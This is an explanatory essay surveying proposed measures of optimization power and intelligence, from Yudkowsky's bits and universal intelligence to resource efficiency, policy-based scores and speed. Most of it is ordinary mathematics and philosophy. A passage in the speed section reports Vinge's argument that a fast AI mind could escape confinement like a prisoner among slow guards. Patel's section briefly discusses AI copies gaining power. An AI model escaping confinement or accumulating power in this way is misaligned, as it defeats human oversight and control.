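Similarly, an agent that could design a spacecraft may be content to watch television. If the television would have been on half the time anyway, the agent scores 1 bit for turning it on, the same as a toddler who wants to watch television and finds the right button.

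We could raise the agent's score by saying that it wanted exactly the sequence of programs it watched, but we would be making up a goal to fit the outcome, as with the thirty coin tosses. A comment on *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* discusses a less artificial case, in which a player could have improved their side's chance of winning by letting someone called Shin play instead. Keeping Shin out was a failure of optimization if the player wanted only for the side to win, but it may have been a success if the player wanted to win unaided or to have fun. The comment recommends attributing only simple goals.

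Simplicity excludes the exact sequence of programs, but not every problematic goal. A reader of *How to measure optimisation power* suggested scoring an agent against every possible goal and taking the highest result, but saw that everyone would then seem to want the laws of physics to hold, and to be succeeding perfectly. That goal is simple, so excluding it requires a sensible baseline. If the laws of physics would have held without the agent, it gets 0 bits for upholding them.

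One can also compare the agent with the best possible strategy for its goal. The difference between their payoffs is called regret, and a commenter on *What is optimization power, formally?* recommended it for judging solutions to a given decision problem. The coin-vaporizing AI and the child both have almost no regret, so the measure doesn't penalize an agent for having an easy goal, but it doesn't distinguish the AI from the child either. The commenter conceded that no definition seemed to fit every case in a non-trivial way, since one could describe a clock as optimizing timekeeping and a rock as optimizing lying around. This problem applies to regret too, because a rock described that way has no regret if nobody moves it.

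A difficult outcome isn't necessarily valuable, either. Suppose solutions to a problem have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. A solver can reach 0.99 with 1 bit of optimization power, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01. Commenters on Armstrong's post attributed this to the problem rather than to any weakness in the solver, because there is sometimes little room for improvement.

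Armstrong's own example compares two copies of the same system, one with a goal that is nearly out of reach. The first copy's goal is to compose a brilliant sonnet, and the second's is to compose one while embodied in the Andromeda galaxy. If one random text in 2<sup>300</sup> is that good, the first copy scores 300 bits when it finishes the poem. For the second copy, all outcomes without a sonnet in Andromeda are equally bad, so it scores 0 until it succeeds. That will take at least 2.5 million years, since Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away. Armstrong still thought the second copy was plausibly more dangerous. It would presumably need to gather energy and materials on an enormous scale.

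A commenter was puzzled, because a sonnet in Andromeda is a smaller target than a sonnet anywhere and so should require more optimization power. Both points are correct. The second copy scores more than 300 bits if it succeeds, but nothing until then. Which of two equally able systems counts as stronger therefore depends on when we compare them.

### What an agent could do if it tried

Since the two sonnet-writers differ only in what they want, we might define strength by the outcomes an agent could attain. The attainable outcomes should be the ones the agent would bring about if it aimed at them, which is what capability means, rather than all those it is physically able to bring about. Suppose a safe has a million possible combinations. Anyone with working fingers is physically able to dial the right one. The owner knows the combination, so they would also succeed if they tried.

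(Counting these outcomes would bring back the problem of how to divide them up. Someone who can open the safe door to any of 90 angles hasn't achieved 90 times as much as someone whose safe has a button.)

A powerful AI on a computer with no screen, speaker, or network connection is a hard case for this reading. It brings about nothing, and it would still bring about nothing if it had a different goal. It is therefore no stronger than a broken calculator when strength is measured by results or by attainable outcomes.

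A commenter on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* wanted to separate optimization power from physical power. He argued that being paralyzed or imprisoned doesn't make a person less intelligent, though it limits what they can do. He proposed comparing the signals that leave a system with random signals sent through the same channel. An AI with a 1-gigabit network connection, for example, could send any of 2<sup>1,000,000,000</sup> transmissions each second. Its optimization power would be the expected utility of the transmission it sends minus the average expected utility of all the possible transmissions. A paralyzed person's nerve signals would likewise be compared only with random nerve signals in the same paralyzed body.

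Another commenter noticed that the result then depends on where an injury is. Damage to the brain changes the signals that leave it and can lower the score. Damage to the nerves in an arm also reduces what random signals could achieve, so it doesn't lower the score in the same way. The proposer thought the measure should work this way.

The method works for a narrow channel but not for a sealed one. If no signal has any effect, every signal leads to the same expected utility and the difference is zero, however brilliant the system is. To give the sealed AI any credit, we have to ask what it would do if we connected it to something. The answer depends on the connection, since a chess program is formidable at a chessboard and useless in a tractor. (What an agent owes to money, position and equipment is the subject of "Separating an agent's skill from its position and resources".)

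### Universal intelligence

One solution is to consider every possible connection and take an average. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence by how well it would do across all computable environments. Each environment is a program that interacts with the agent in steps. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The rewards in one environment never add up to more than 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

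$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

*E* is the set of all such environments, and μ is one of them. *V* is agent π's expected total reward in μ. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length of its shortest program on a chosen reference machine. The factor 2<sup>−*K*(μ)</sup> is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity. Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it has to learn from what it observes to do well across many of them.

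Suppose the formula is applied to only three environments, whose shortest programs have 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. A specialist gets the full reward in the 3-bit environment and nothing in the others, so it scores 0.125. A generalist gets half the reward in all three and scores 0.203. Now suppose that on another reference machine, the specialist's environment needs only 1 bit, while the one that needed 2 bits now needs 3. The specialist then scores 0.5 and the generalist 0.328, so their ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

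The choice of reference machine matters more here than the choice of language does for the complexity of a long string, because the formula uses complexity as an exponent. A difference of 5,000 bits between two machines can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2<sup>5,000</sup>.

In an extreme case, a 1-bit program on the reference machine produces an environment with two buttons. The environment gives the full reward to an agent that always presses the left button, and never gives anything to an agent whose first press is on the right. It has a weight of 1/2, and the usual way of writing programs keeps the total of all weights from exceeding 1. A device that can only press left therefore scores at least 1/2, while a brilliant agent that happens to try the right button first scores at most 1/2. The formula allows this machine, though nobody would choose it deliberately.

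Universal intelligence has clear advantages over scoring actual results. It averages over chance, so an agent gets no extra credit for winning the lottery. It tests every agent on the same goals, so an agent doesn't lose points for wanting only to watch television or to have a sonnet in Andromeda. It also gives the sealed AI credit for what it would do in other environments.

But in this common test each environment supplies the reward, so an agent that cared only about its own television might ignore the rewards and score badly, even if it was very good at getting what it wanted. With a dangerous AI, people want to know how effectively it would pursue its own goal. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* pointed out that working out an agent's goal rigorously is a great unsolved problem.

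The average may also have little to do with our world. If the shortest program for an environment like ours has 1,000 bits, its weight is 2<sup>−1,000</sup>, so an agent could be helpless in that environment and lose almost none of its score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Tyler, the critic of Yudkowsky's measure, still found Legg's AIQ much more reasonable. AIQ is a practical test that approximates universal intelligence by sampling environments. Another commenter recalled a suggestion to test how well an agent can achieve narrow goals in a canonical set of environments, but thought this was far from a formal definition.

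### Reaching the target despite disturbances

Legg and Hutter change the environment and see whether the agent still succeeds. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) instead considers what happens when a single system is disturbed. Flint treats the agent and its environment as one physical system. He calls it an optimizing system if it tends to move from a broad set of configurations to a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. He calls the broad set the basin of attraction.

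Flint's simplest example is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly adjusts the guess to reduce (*x*<sup>2</sup> − 2)<sup>2</sup>. If someone changes the guess while the program is running, it can still arrive at 1.41421. Few programs can recover from that kind of interference. Flint takes the basin to include every number the computer can store, but with the step size in his code, the basin is smaller. Changing the guess to 10 still leads to 1.41421, but changing it to −1 makes the program settle on −1.41421, and changing it to 30 makes the guesses grow without limit.

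A team of builders is a much more robust example. They will build the house if sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint, even if someone removes a few walls during the night. Billiard balls aren't an optimizing system, because moving one ball while they are rolling changes the arrangement they come to rest in.

Flint measures the strength of an optimizing system mainly by its robustness, meaning how many kinds of disturbance it can withstand and how large those disturbances can be. He compares a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If nothing interferes, the ball reaches the bottom in both cases, so the two systems score the same on results. If someone builds a barrier halfway down, the ball on its own stops there, but the robot can lift the ball over it. Flint says the system with the robot optimizes more strongly.

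The robot also adds weaknesses that a ball alone doesn't have. Changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it or make it carry the ball to the top of the valley. Flint still counts the system with the robot as more robust overall, but he gives no rule for weighing its ability to overcome barriers against its vulnerability to memory errors. His definition therefore ranks two systems clearly only if one withstands every disturbance the other can.

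On the other hand, the definition handles luck well. A slight disturbance to the lottery draw would have produced a different winner, so nothing was steering the prize to the person who won. The definition also answers an objection by the AI researcher Daniel Filan that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water molecules in a small region. In Flint's terms, the target set is no smaller than the basin, because the cap only keeps in molecules that were already inside. A molecule that someone puts outside the bottle doesn't tend to return.

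Flint's idea of retargetability comes closer to describing the range of outcomes a system could reach. A system is retargetable if a tiny physical change gives it a different target that it pursues just as robustly. Changing a few entries in a robot's memory can make it deliver a vase to another room, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different place in the valley.

A reviewer of the essay identified several limits. Under its definition, a system either reaches the target set or doesn't, while Yudkowsky's improbability comes in degrees. Flint's example of a person trying to make money doesn't fit easily, since no bank balance is the final target. The definition also needs a way to measure size before anyone can call the target small compared with the basin. If the target fills 1/1,024 of the basin, we could call that 10 bits, but this is the same as Yudkowsky's score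 when every configuration in the basin is equally likely.

The reviewer also thought the condition about disturbances was redundant, because a system that is still in its basin after a disturbance will, by definition, still reach the target. On this view, the robot simply widens the basin to include configurations with barriers.

The reviewer's main objection was that Flint leaves out learning. Legg and Hutter's definition requires an agent to steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing in advance which one it is in. A tree that regrows after someone cuts it down at the base is very robust, but only in soil and air. The reviewer warned that studying "optimization risks" without considering learning would mean grouping AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which need very different solutions.

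### Winning against an opponent

Another proposal defines strength by competition. Suppose two agents want a room to end up in incompatible states. If the room reliably ends up as one of them wants, that agent is stronger. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* described this as putting several optimizers in a room and seeing which one is left, or whose goal has been achieved.

Opposition can distinguish agents that get the same score when left alone. The child who lays the coin tails up and the AI that vaporizes it both score 1 bit, but an opponent who wants heads can turn the child's coin over and will have a much harder time with the AI. Armstrong made a similar point about exhaustive search, which may look immensely powerful with unlimited time and no interference but loses almost all its power when competent opponents try to stop it.

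He considered turning this into a score by measuring a system's optimization power while humans try to stop it from reaching its goal. A powerful system with a nearly impossible goal would score very low, so he suggested using the difference between its scores with and without opposition. Suppose an exhaustive search scores 10 bits alone and 0 against opponents, while a careful planner scores 10 and 9. The search loses 10 bits and the planner loses 1, so this measure sensibly ranks the planner higher. But a system that does nothing scores 0 in both conditions and loses no bits, so the difference can't be the whole measure.

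Contests can also be unfair because some goals are easier than others. Suppose a guard wants a vase to survive for a year and a vandal wants to break it. The vandal makes one attempt a day, and the guard has a 99% chance of stopping each one. The vase has only about a 2.5% chance of surviving the year, so the vandal nearly always wins, even though the guard stops almost every attempt. We could make the contest fairer by having them swap goals and play again, as chess players swap colors. Swapping also helps with the sonnet in Andromeda, since an agent that wants no sonnet there would otherwise win by doing nothing.

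The greatest difficulty is turning the results of contests into a ranking. The commenter who proposed the room recognized that the definition assumes a robust order, in which agents with similar ranks might beat each other but one with a far higher rank almost always wins. Such an order may not exist. If A reliably beats B, B reliably beats C and C reliably beats A, no set of scores can put each winner above the agent it beats. A critic observed that predators can form such circles in nature, and that organisms' fitness depends on their environment. He thought that getting a single number would require testing the organisms in a standard set of environments.

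One formal version avoids circularity by using a series of increasingly demanding opponents. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) examines a measure that Bill Hibbard proposed in 2011 for agents in a competitive game of predicting sequences. It ranks agents by the growth rate of the computing time used by the opponents they can defeat. At step 50 of a game, for example, an opponent whose computing time grows as *n*<sup>2</sup> needs 2,500 units of time, while one whose time grows as 2<sup>*n*</sup> needs about 10<sup>15</sup>. An agent that can defeat both kinds of opponent ranks higher than one that can defeat only the first. The paper keeps this idea but calls Hibbard's way of measuring growth somewhat arbitrary, and surveys several alternatives that give similar intelligence measures.

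Hibbard's measure covers only one kind of game, and any definition based on contests leaves out tasks that nobody opposes. A defender of the contest definition came to see this omission as a flaw, because solving a given problem for five dollars may take a great deal of intelligence even if no other agent cares whether anyone solves it.

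## Separating an agent's skill from its position and resources

Wealth also helps agents win contests, and a dull agent with far more resources will usually beat a brilliant one. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem as soon as Yudkowsky proposed his measure. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, he said it wasn't yet clear what distinguished the measure from wealth and power, which also let people reach goals that looked unlikely beforehand. Another commenter saw wealth as a way of outsourcing intelligence, since people who buy a phone are paying for the intelligence of the engineers who designed it. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with raw optimization power in an arbitrary domain, and promised to explain the difference the next day.

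Armstrong later pointed out that, by Yudkowsky's measure, an idiot king has more optimization power than a brilliant peasant. Likewise, a naive search program running across the whole internet has more than a much better program on Colossus, a codebreaking computer of the Second World War. Armstrong didn't consider this a drawback, because he wanted to know how powerful a system actually is, not how powerful it could be in other circumstances. But the scores don't show what would happen if the king and the peasant changed places, which matters for any agent that may gain resources later.

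What an agent can achieve depends on its surroundings as well as its possessions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's first post guessed that he could build a motor vehicle if he had a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he might manage only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he spoke of "optimization processes", since building a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science, and no single engineer deserves all the credit. He raised a similar question about whole species in *New report*, an outline of his study of how fast AI might improve, asking how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from humans being individually smarter and how much from their ability to accumulate knowledge.

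Like wealth, knowledge can raise an agent's score without making the agent more skilled. Suppose a bank account has a random 40-bit password, so a single guess has about one chance in a trillion. If somebody tells the village idiot the password, he can type it in and score 40 bits, while the cleverest person in the village scores nothing without it.

### Power divided by resources

In a reply to Hanson published on 28 October 2008, Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, we should divide optimization power by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimization that went into the system. "Cross-domain" excludes devices such as pocket calculators, which do arithmetic on very little electricity but can't do anything else.

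Dividing each agent's score by the number of workers reverses the ranking of the king and the peasant. Suppose the king's goal is a full granary, and only one household in a million has as much grain as he does, so he scores 20 bits. He employs 10,000 workers, which gives 0.002 bits per worker. The peasant works alone and does better than all but one household in a thousand, which gives about 10 bits per worker.

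Yudkowsky also wanted to explain why evolution seems stupid by human standards even though nobody can yet build a butterfly. He argued in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and 10<sup>44</sup> experiments would produce things far superior to biology.

Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that the method was naive. Yudkowsky gave the example of one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both achieve 40 bits per trillion operations, but he thought the second was probably the better design.

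A comparison with blind search supports him. To reach 40 bits, blind search must test about 2<sup>40</sup> candidates, or 1.1 trillion. If each test takes one operation, the first mind does barely better than random guessing. For 80 bits, blind search would need about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, while the second mind needs only two trillion. Bits are logarithms, so doubling the number of bits can far more than double the difficulty.

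Dividing by resources can also favor weak systems that use few of them. One critic imagined two AIs, one running on a supercomputer and thinking at a third-grade level, the other running on a phone with a thousandth of the resources and thinking at a second-grade level. Most people would call the first more intelligent, but the phone AI has the higher ratio unless the supercomputer AI scores at least a thousand times as many bits.

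### Resources without a common unit

Most agents use several resources at once, so comparing their efficiency requires deciding how much each resource counts. Suppose two programs each score 40 bits on the same task. Program A uses 10 units of processor time and 40 of memory, while program B uses 60 of processor time and 10 of memory. If a unit of memory counts the same as a unit of processor time, A uses 50 units and B uses 70, so A is more efficient. If memory counts double, A uses 90 and B uses 80, so B is more efficient.

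If we settle this with market prices, as economists would, an agent's measured intelligence depends on the market. A shortage that doubled the price of memory would make B count as more intelligent than A, though neither program had changed. Yudkowsky complained that prices leave the valuing to hedge funds, so a society with stupid hedge funds gets stupid valuations. Prices are also no help in measuring the intelligence of the economy itself.

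He also considered AI researcher Steve Omohundro's principle that a well-designed AI should divide its resources so that moving a little from one task to another never raises its expected utility. This gives an exchange rate between resources within the AI, but we can rely on it only if we already know the AI is well designed. If an AI would give up one unit of memory for two units of processor time, memory may be twice as valuable, or the AI may be half as good at using its processor.

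Information is even harder to count, because two copies of a file are worth about as much as one. Yudkowsky asked how much of a resource he uses up when he draws on a thousand memories to write an essay.

Energy is a possible common unit. Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, divides the power a system draws by its weighted score on a fixed list of tasks, so a lower result is better. The result belongs to an algorithm and its hardware together. In Perrier's example, the same neural network is least efficient on an ordinary processor, better on a graphics chip, and best on a neuromorphic chip, whose artificial neurons update only when they are active. (This order follows from assumptions about how much each chip wastes, not from measurements.)

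Perrier does separate the hardware from the algorithm in a lower bound on the number of watts per unit of intelligence:

$$\Phi\ \ge\ \frac{k_BT\ln 2\cdot F}{\alpha\,\tau}$$

*k<sub>B</sub>T* ln 2 is the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit, about 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules at room temperature, and τ is the running time. *F* is the factor by which the hardware's energy use exceeds the minimum the algorithm needs. α is the most intelligence the algorithm can get from one irreversible operation, meaning one that destroys information. Better hardware lowers *F* and a better algorithm raises α, so α is the term in the formula closest to skill. But Perrier assumes, without deriving it, that intelligence is at most proportional to the number of irreversible operations. Energy also doesn't account for the password, since the village idiot uses hardly any energy to type it.

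Hanson preferred to describe an agent by a production function, which economists use to relate output to inputs. This gives a curve that shows what the agent achieves with each quantity of resources, rather than a single ratio. Suppose one program scores 10 bits with 1 unit of computing and 20 bits with 100 units, while another scores 5 bits and 40 bits with the same amounts. The first is better when computing is scarce and the second when it is plentiful. A commenter proposed that the ability to use extra resources should count as a dimension of intelligence.

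Yudkowsky replied that economists who take the slope of such a curve are also dividing output by resources. He added that data on the market value of human IQ cover only differences among humans, and asked how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run their hedge fund. A production function also requires a list of tasks and inputs, and a creative agent may find a route to its goal that isn't on the list.

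In the end, Yudkowsky thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one agent ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources. The two programs whose curves cross would then be unranked, which seems right. We could rank the king and the peasant only if we knew how each would do with the other's resources.

A commenter on the same post objected more fundamentally that whether something is a resource depends on what the agent ultimately wants. The commenter defined a resource as something that an agent could use for several goals and that is unavailable for the others once spent on one. A forest is a resource to a shipbuilder, but it is the goal itself for someone who only wants it to survive.

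Efficiency therefore matters only for intermediate goals. A builder who saves bricks on the wall has more for the chimney. But the coin-vaporizing AI had only one goal, so any energy it saved would have been worthless to it. An outsider can still calculate its bits per joule, but the low ratio isn't evidence of poor judgment.

### The share of policies that would do as well

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a measure that doesn't divide by resources. It holds the agent's body, possessions and surroundings fixed and varies only its policy, the rule that determines what the agent does after any series of observations. The question is how likely a randomly chosen policy would be to do at least as well, if simpler policies are more likely. The score of a policy π is

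$$g(\pi)=-\log_2\sum_{\pi'\,:\,E_{\pi'}[u]\,\ge\,E_{\pi}[u]}\xi(\pi')$$

Here *E*<sub>π</sub>[*u*] is the expected utility of following π in that body and situation. ξ(π′) is the prior probability of another policy π′, roughly 2<sup>−*K*</sup> if the shortest program for π′ is *K* bits long.

This is Yudkowsky's formula with policies in place of outcomes. It handles gambles, because a policy with a higher expected utility never gets a lower score. In 2008 Yudkowsky had already suggested counting plans, and a commenter on *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* had compared an agent's signals with random ones. The commenter weighted all signals equally, whereas Kosoy gives more weight to simple policies. Nearly all sequences of nerve signals would make a body twitch on the floor, so under equal weighting anyone who crossed a room would score a very large number of bits.

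Suppose the king's stewards keep his granary full whatever he does, unless he interferes. If policies with half the total probability would do at least as well as his, he scores 1 bit. The peasant feeds his family only if he gets several things right. If just three policies do at least as well as his, including his own, and their shortest programs have 12, 13 and 13 bits, their total probability is

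$$2^{-12}+2^{-13}+2^{-13}=2^{-11}$$

and he scores 11 bits. The king has far more grain, but the peasant has shown more skill.

A genius on the same throne who wanted only a full granary would also score 1 bit, so the king's score doesn't prove that he is an idiot. The measure reflects the skill an agent shows in one situation, so a fair comparison of two agents needs a situation that is demanding for both, or an average over many situations, as in Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence.

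The village idiot's score depends on when we start measuring. If we start before anyone tells him the password, his policy is just "type in whatever they tell you". If that policy can be written as a 15-bit program, his score can't exceed 15 bits. If we start after he has heard the password, it is part of his policy. Nearly every policy that opens the account at the first attempt must then contain the password's 40 random bits, so he scores about 40 bits or more.

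Complicated goals inflate scores in the same way. If an agent's goal takes 300 bits to describe, any policy that reliably pursues it has to contain that description, which makes such policies rarer by a factor of about 2<sup>300</sup>. Kosoy therefore recommends correcting for the length of the goal's description when comparing agents with different goals.

Like universal intelligence, the score is uncomputable and depends on the programming language. Changing the language could easily alter the peasant's 11 bits by more than the difference between his score and the king's. Even if we knew the shortest program for every policy, we would still have to predict what each policy would lead to in the agent's actual situation.

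The formula also ignores computation. With unlimited time, a short program could play perfect chess by exhaustive search. No chess player can therefore score more bits than the length of that program, and a grandmaster gets no credit for finding a move in five minutes. Kosoy's formula here is the version for unlimited computing power. (The section "Whether speed alone makes a stronger optimizer" considers time as a resource.)

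### What one observation is worth

Another way to account for the password is to treat information as a resource. Wentworth asked how many bits of optimization an agent can gain by observing one bit of information.

If an agent has a single fixed target, observing one bit can add at most one bit of optimization. An agent that can't see the bit can guess it, and a random guess is right half the time. Seeing the bit can therefore at most double the best chance of success, and doubling a probability is worth one bit. By the same argument, 40 observed bits are worth at most 40 bits of optimization. The village idiot received 40 bits of information and raised his chance of opening the account by 40 bits, so we can credit him with the difference, which is zero.

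But an agent can gain far more if we measure how much control it has over the outcome. Imagine a machine that prints any 100-bit number the agent chooses, provided that a lever is in the correct position, left or right. If the lever is in the wrong position, the machine prints nothing. An agent that doesn't know the correct position gets its number printed half the time, so it has 50 bits of control on average. If it can see the correct position, it has 100. A single observed bit has unlocked 50 bits, and with a 1,000-bit number it would unlock 500. (For any one chosen number, seeing the position still only doubles the chance of success.)

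Wentworth discussed a counterexample with this effect and suggested that each observed bit might double the agent's bits of optimization, which would make the gain exponential. With ten levers that all have to be correct, the agent starts with about 0.1 bits of control. Each lever position it learns doubles that amount, until it has 100 bits.

However, doubling isn't always the limit. Suppose the agent chooses 0 or 1, and a hidden coin toss determines whether a machine reverses the choice. Seeing the coin raises the agent's control over the result from 0 bits to 1 bit, which is more than double.

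One commenter thought there might be no general limit on how much the last piece of information can add. He described a scrambling function whose output is unpredictable to anyone missing even one bit of its input, so the other bits seem worthless until the last one makes the whole output predictable. The reply was that an agent missing one bit can work out what to do for each of its two possible values and pick one, so it already has an even chance of being right.

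So if optimization means control, there is no fixed rate for converting observations into optimization. The meaning of optimization also matters for another proposal. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* measures "intelligence power" by the mutual information between an agent's possible actions and future observable states, which is how much we could learn about either by knowing the other. It argues that high mutual information requires a good predictive model and therefore a lot of computation. But if a king chose his decrees by rolling dice, each decree would still affect the country differently. His position would give him more mutual information than the peasant has, and the measure would count effects he didn't want as much as those he did.

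### Intelligence and authority

*The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (Patel, 2026) revisits the dispute over position and skill. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers, had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. Someone pointed out that this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel agreed that he had defined power instead, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

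Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong idea of where power comes from, because their designers isolated and rewarded strategic reasoning. Outside games, he argues, power depends more on having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. His example is Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. Patel accepts that an AI could have a politician's skills and drives, but he thinks training AI to be very good at tasks such as coding isn't strongly related to gaining power.

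Patel argues that intelligence does more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel also cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ is only modestly correlated with their income, while a nation's average IQ is strongly correlated with how well it does. The national correlation is weaker evidence for Patel's claim than it appears, because richer countries can also afford the schools and health care that raise test scores. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink the rest of the world.

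A commenter replied that people need authority because they have to combine abilities held by different people. For example, a politician may not know what physics would allow him to do, and a great physicist who does know may be foolish about society. An AI could understand both and run as thousands of nearly identical copies that cooperate without having to win each other's trust. This is a good answer to the claim that cooperation limits what intelligence can do, provided the copies share a goal. It is less convincing about authority, since the copies would still need people to obey them, or some way of managing without people.

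Patel's examples count against any measure based only on results, but Kosoy's measure can handle some of them. If we hold Stalin's office fixed, the measure gives him little credit for the obedience it brought, because most simple policies for a dictator would also have moved armies. If we start from his childhood as a cobbler's son in Georgia, the measure could give him a lot of credit for his rise, though we would have to estimate how often someone who behaved as he did would have risen to power.

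## Whether speed alone makes a stronger optimizer

Every agent uses time, and people disagree about whether saving it makes an agent any stronger. Suppose we move a program that searches for mathematical proofs to a computer twice as fast. It tries the same steps in the same order and finds the same proofs in half the time. The argument that this adds no strength has two premises and a conclusion:

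1. An optimizer's strength is its ability to reach outcomes that are hard to reach.
2. Running the same optimizer faster doesn't change which outcomes it can eventually reach.
3. Therefore, speed alone adds no strength.

Yudkowsky's measure fits the first premise because it depends only on the outcome, not on how long the optimizer took. In the comments on *Measuring Optimization Power*, he called the program that plays perfect checkers the "maximally powerful (if not maximally efficient)" optimizer for that game. By that standard, a version that took a century to make each move would be just as powerful.

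### The fast dog and the patient clerk

The best-known support for the second premise comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. He used "weak superhumanity" for a mind that thinks like a human but faster. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than extra speed, though he found it hard to say precisely what it would be like.

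Vinge also thought that after a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity never grows would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. A deterministic program with *n* bits of memory and no input will literally repeat itself if it runs long enough. It has at most 2<sup>*n*</sup> different states, and once it returns to an earlier state it repeats everything that followed, so a faster clock only makes it start repeating sooner.

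Bostrom makes a similar distinction in *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a summary for a reading group on the book, a speed superintelligence does what a human does, but faster, while a quality superintelligence does intellectual tasks that humans can't do in practice. Bostrom also describes a collective superintelligence, made up of many smaller minds. The summary compares this to baking, where one baker can be better than another by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones.

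Even quality superintelligence is defined partly by speed. *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, defines it as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Without the speed condition, the definition would include a brilliant mind that took a million years to produce each idea.

Bostrom also argues that the different kinds of superintelligence have the same "indirect reach", because each could eventually create the others. Their "direct reach" differs because they start out good at different tasks. A fast human-level mind, for example, could spend thousands of years of its own time designing a better mind. Presumably a fast dog couldn't, so the dog is a more convincing example than a fast human would be.

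A clerk with pencil, paper and unlimited time could work through any computer program by hand, including the program of a superintelligence. If strength depends only on what an agent can *eventually* reach, the clerk is as strong as the superintelligence, so quality adds no more strength than speed does. We can avoid this conclusion only by limiting the time available, and then speed can matter.

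### Deadlines, decay and rivals

Real agents do have limited time. A mathematician who would need 500 years to find a proof will die without finding it, but the same mathematician thinking ten times as fast would need only 50.

Yudkowsky's measure already accounts for speed, as Armstrong told Tyler in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power*, because a search that misses its deadline scores nothing. Suppose exactly one of eight trillion candidates is acceptable. An agent that can test a trillion before its deadline has a one in eight chance of success, while an agent eight times as fast is certain to succeed.

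Tyler conceded that his objection about exhaustive search was largely ineffectual. He still wanted the limits stated, because ten minutes of exhaustive search gets one score and ten years gets another. If the score belongs to a whole system, as Armstrong held, moving the proof program to a faster computer leaves the algorithm unchanged but can produce a stronger system. (Tyler's other complaint was that even a score with a time limit applies to only one problem, while "optimization power" suggests a more general ability.)

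The second premise also fails when the world changes while the agent works. An ice sculptor in the sun who carves more slowly than the block melts will never finish a swan, however long we wait.

Speed matters even more when an optimizer has rivals. Vinge imagined a prisoner locked in a house by people who think a million times more slowly. One week for the guards would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner, so Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out. He thought weak superhumanity, meaning a mind that is only faster than a human's, could escape confinement in the same way, even though he expected such a mind to burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

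But the prisoner can't speed up the guards. A one-minute conversation with them would last almost two years for the prisoner. *Superintelligence 6*, another summary from the same reading group, reports a more general form of this objection from the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that speeding up human thought can't speed up progress very much because progress will soon have to wait for slower processes. If a research project is 60% thinking and 40% waiting for experiments, even infinitely fast thought would make the project only two and a half times as fast.

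### What doubling the speed buys

We can calculate how much speed helps blind search, which tests random candidates and keeps the best. Suppose a searcher has time for *N* independent draws from the baseline distribution before a deadline, and outcomes are graded so finely that ties never happen. We want to find the average optimization power, in bits, of the best draw.

It is easier to start in nats, using natural logarithms. A single draw has probability *e*<sup>−*s*</sup> of scoring more than *s* nats, since that is what the score means. The lifetimes of light bulbs that fail at random without ageing follow the same rule, if their average lifetime is 1. The best of *N* draws therefore corresponds to the last of *N* bulbs to fail. With *N* bulbs burning, the first failure comes after an average time of 1/*N*. The next takes a further 1/(*N* − 1), because one bulb fewer is burning, and so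 on until the last bulb burns alone for an average time of 1. Adding up these times gives the *N*th harmonic number, *H<sub>N</sub>*, and dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits:

$$\frac{H_N}{\ln 2}=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N\right)\approx\log_2 N+0.83$$

| Draws before the deadline | Average score in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 4.23 |
| 1,000 | 10.80 |
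| 2,000 | 11.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.76 |

(The score for one draw is the 1.44 bits that chance earns on Yudkowsky's scale.)

Doubling the searcher's speed doubles the number of draws, *N*. This adds 0.72 bits when *N* goes from one to two, and nearly 1 bit when *N* is already large. For a searcher that already makes many draws, a million-fold speed-up adds only about 20 bits.

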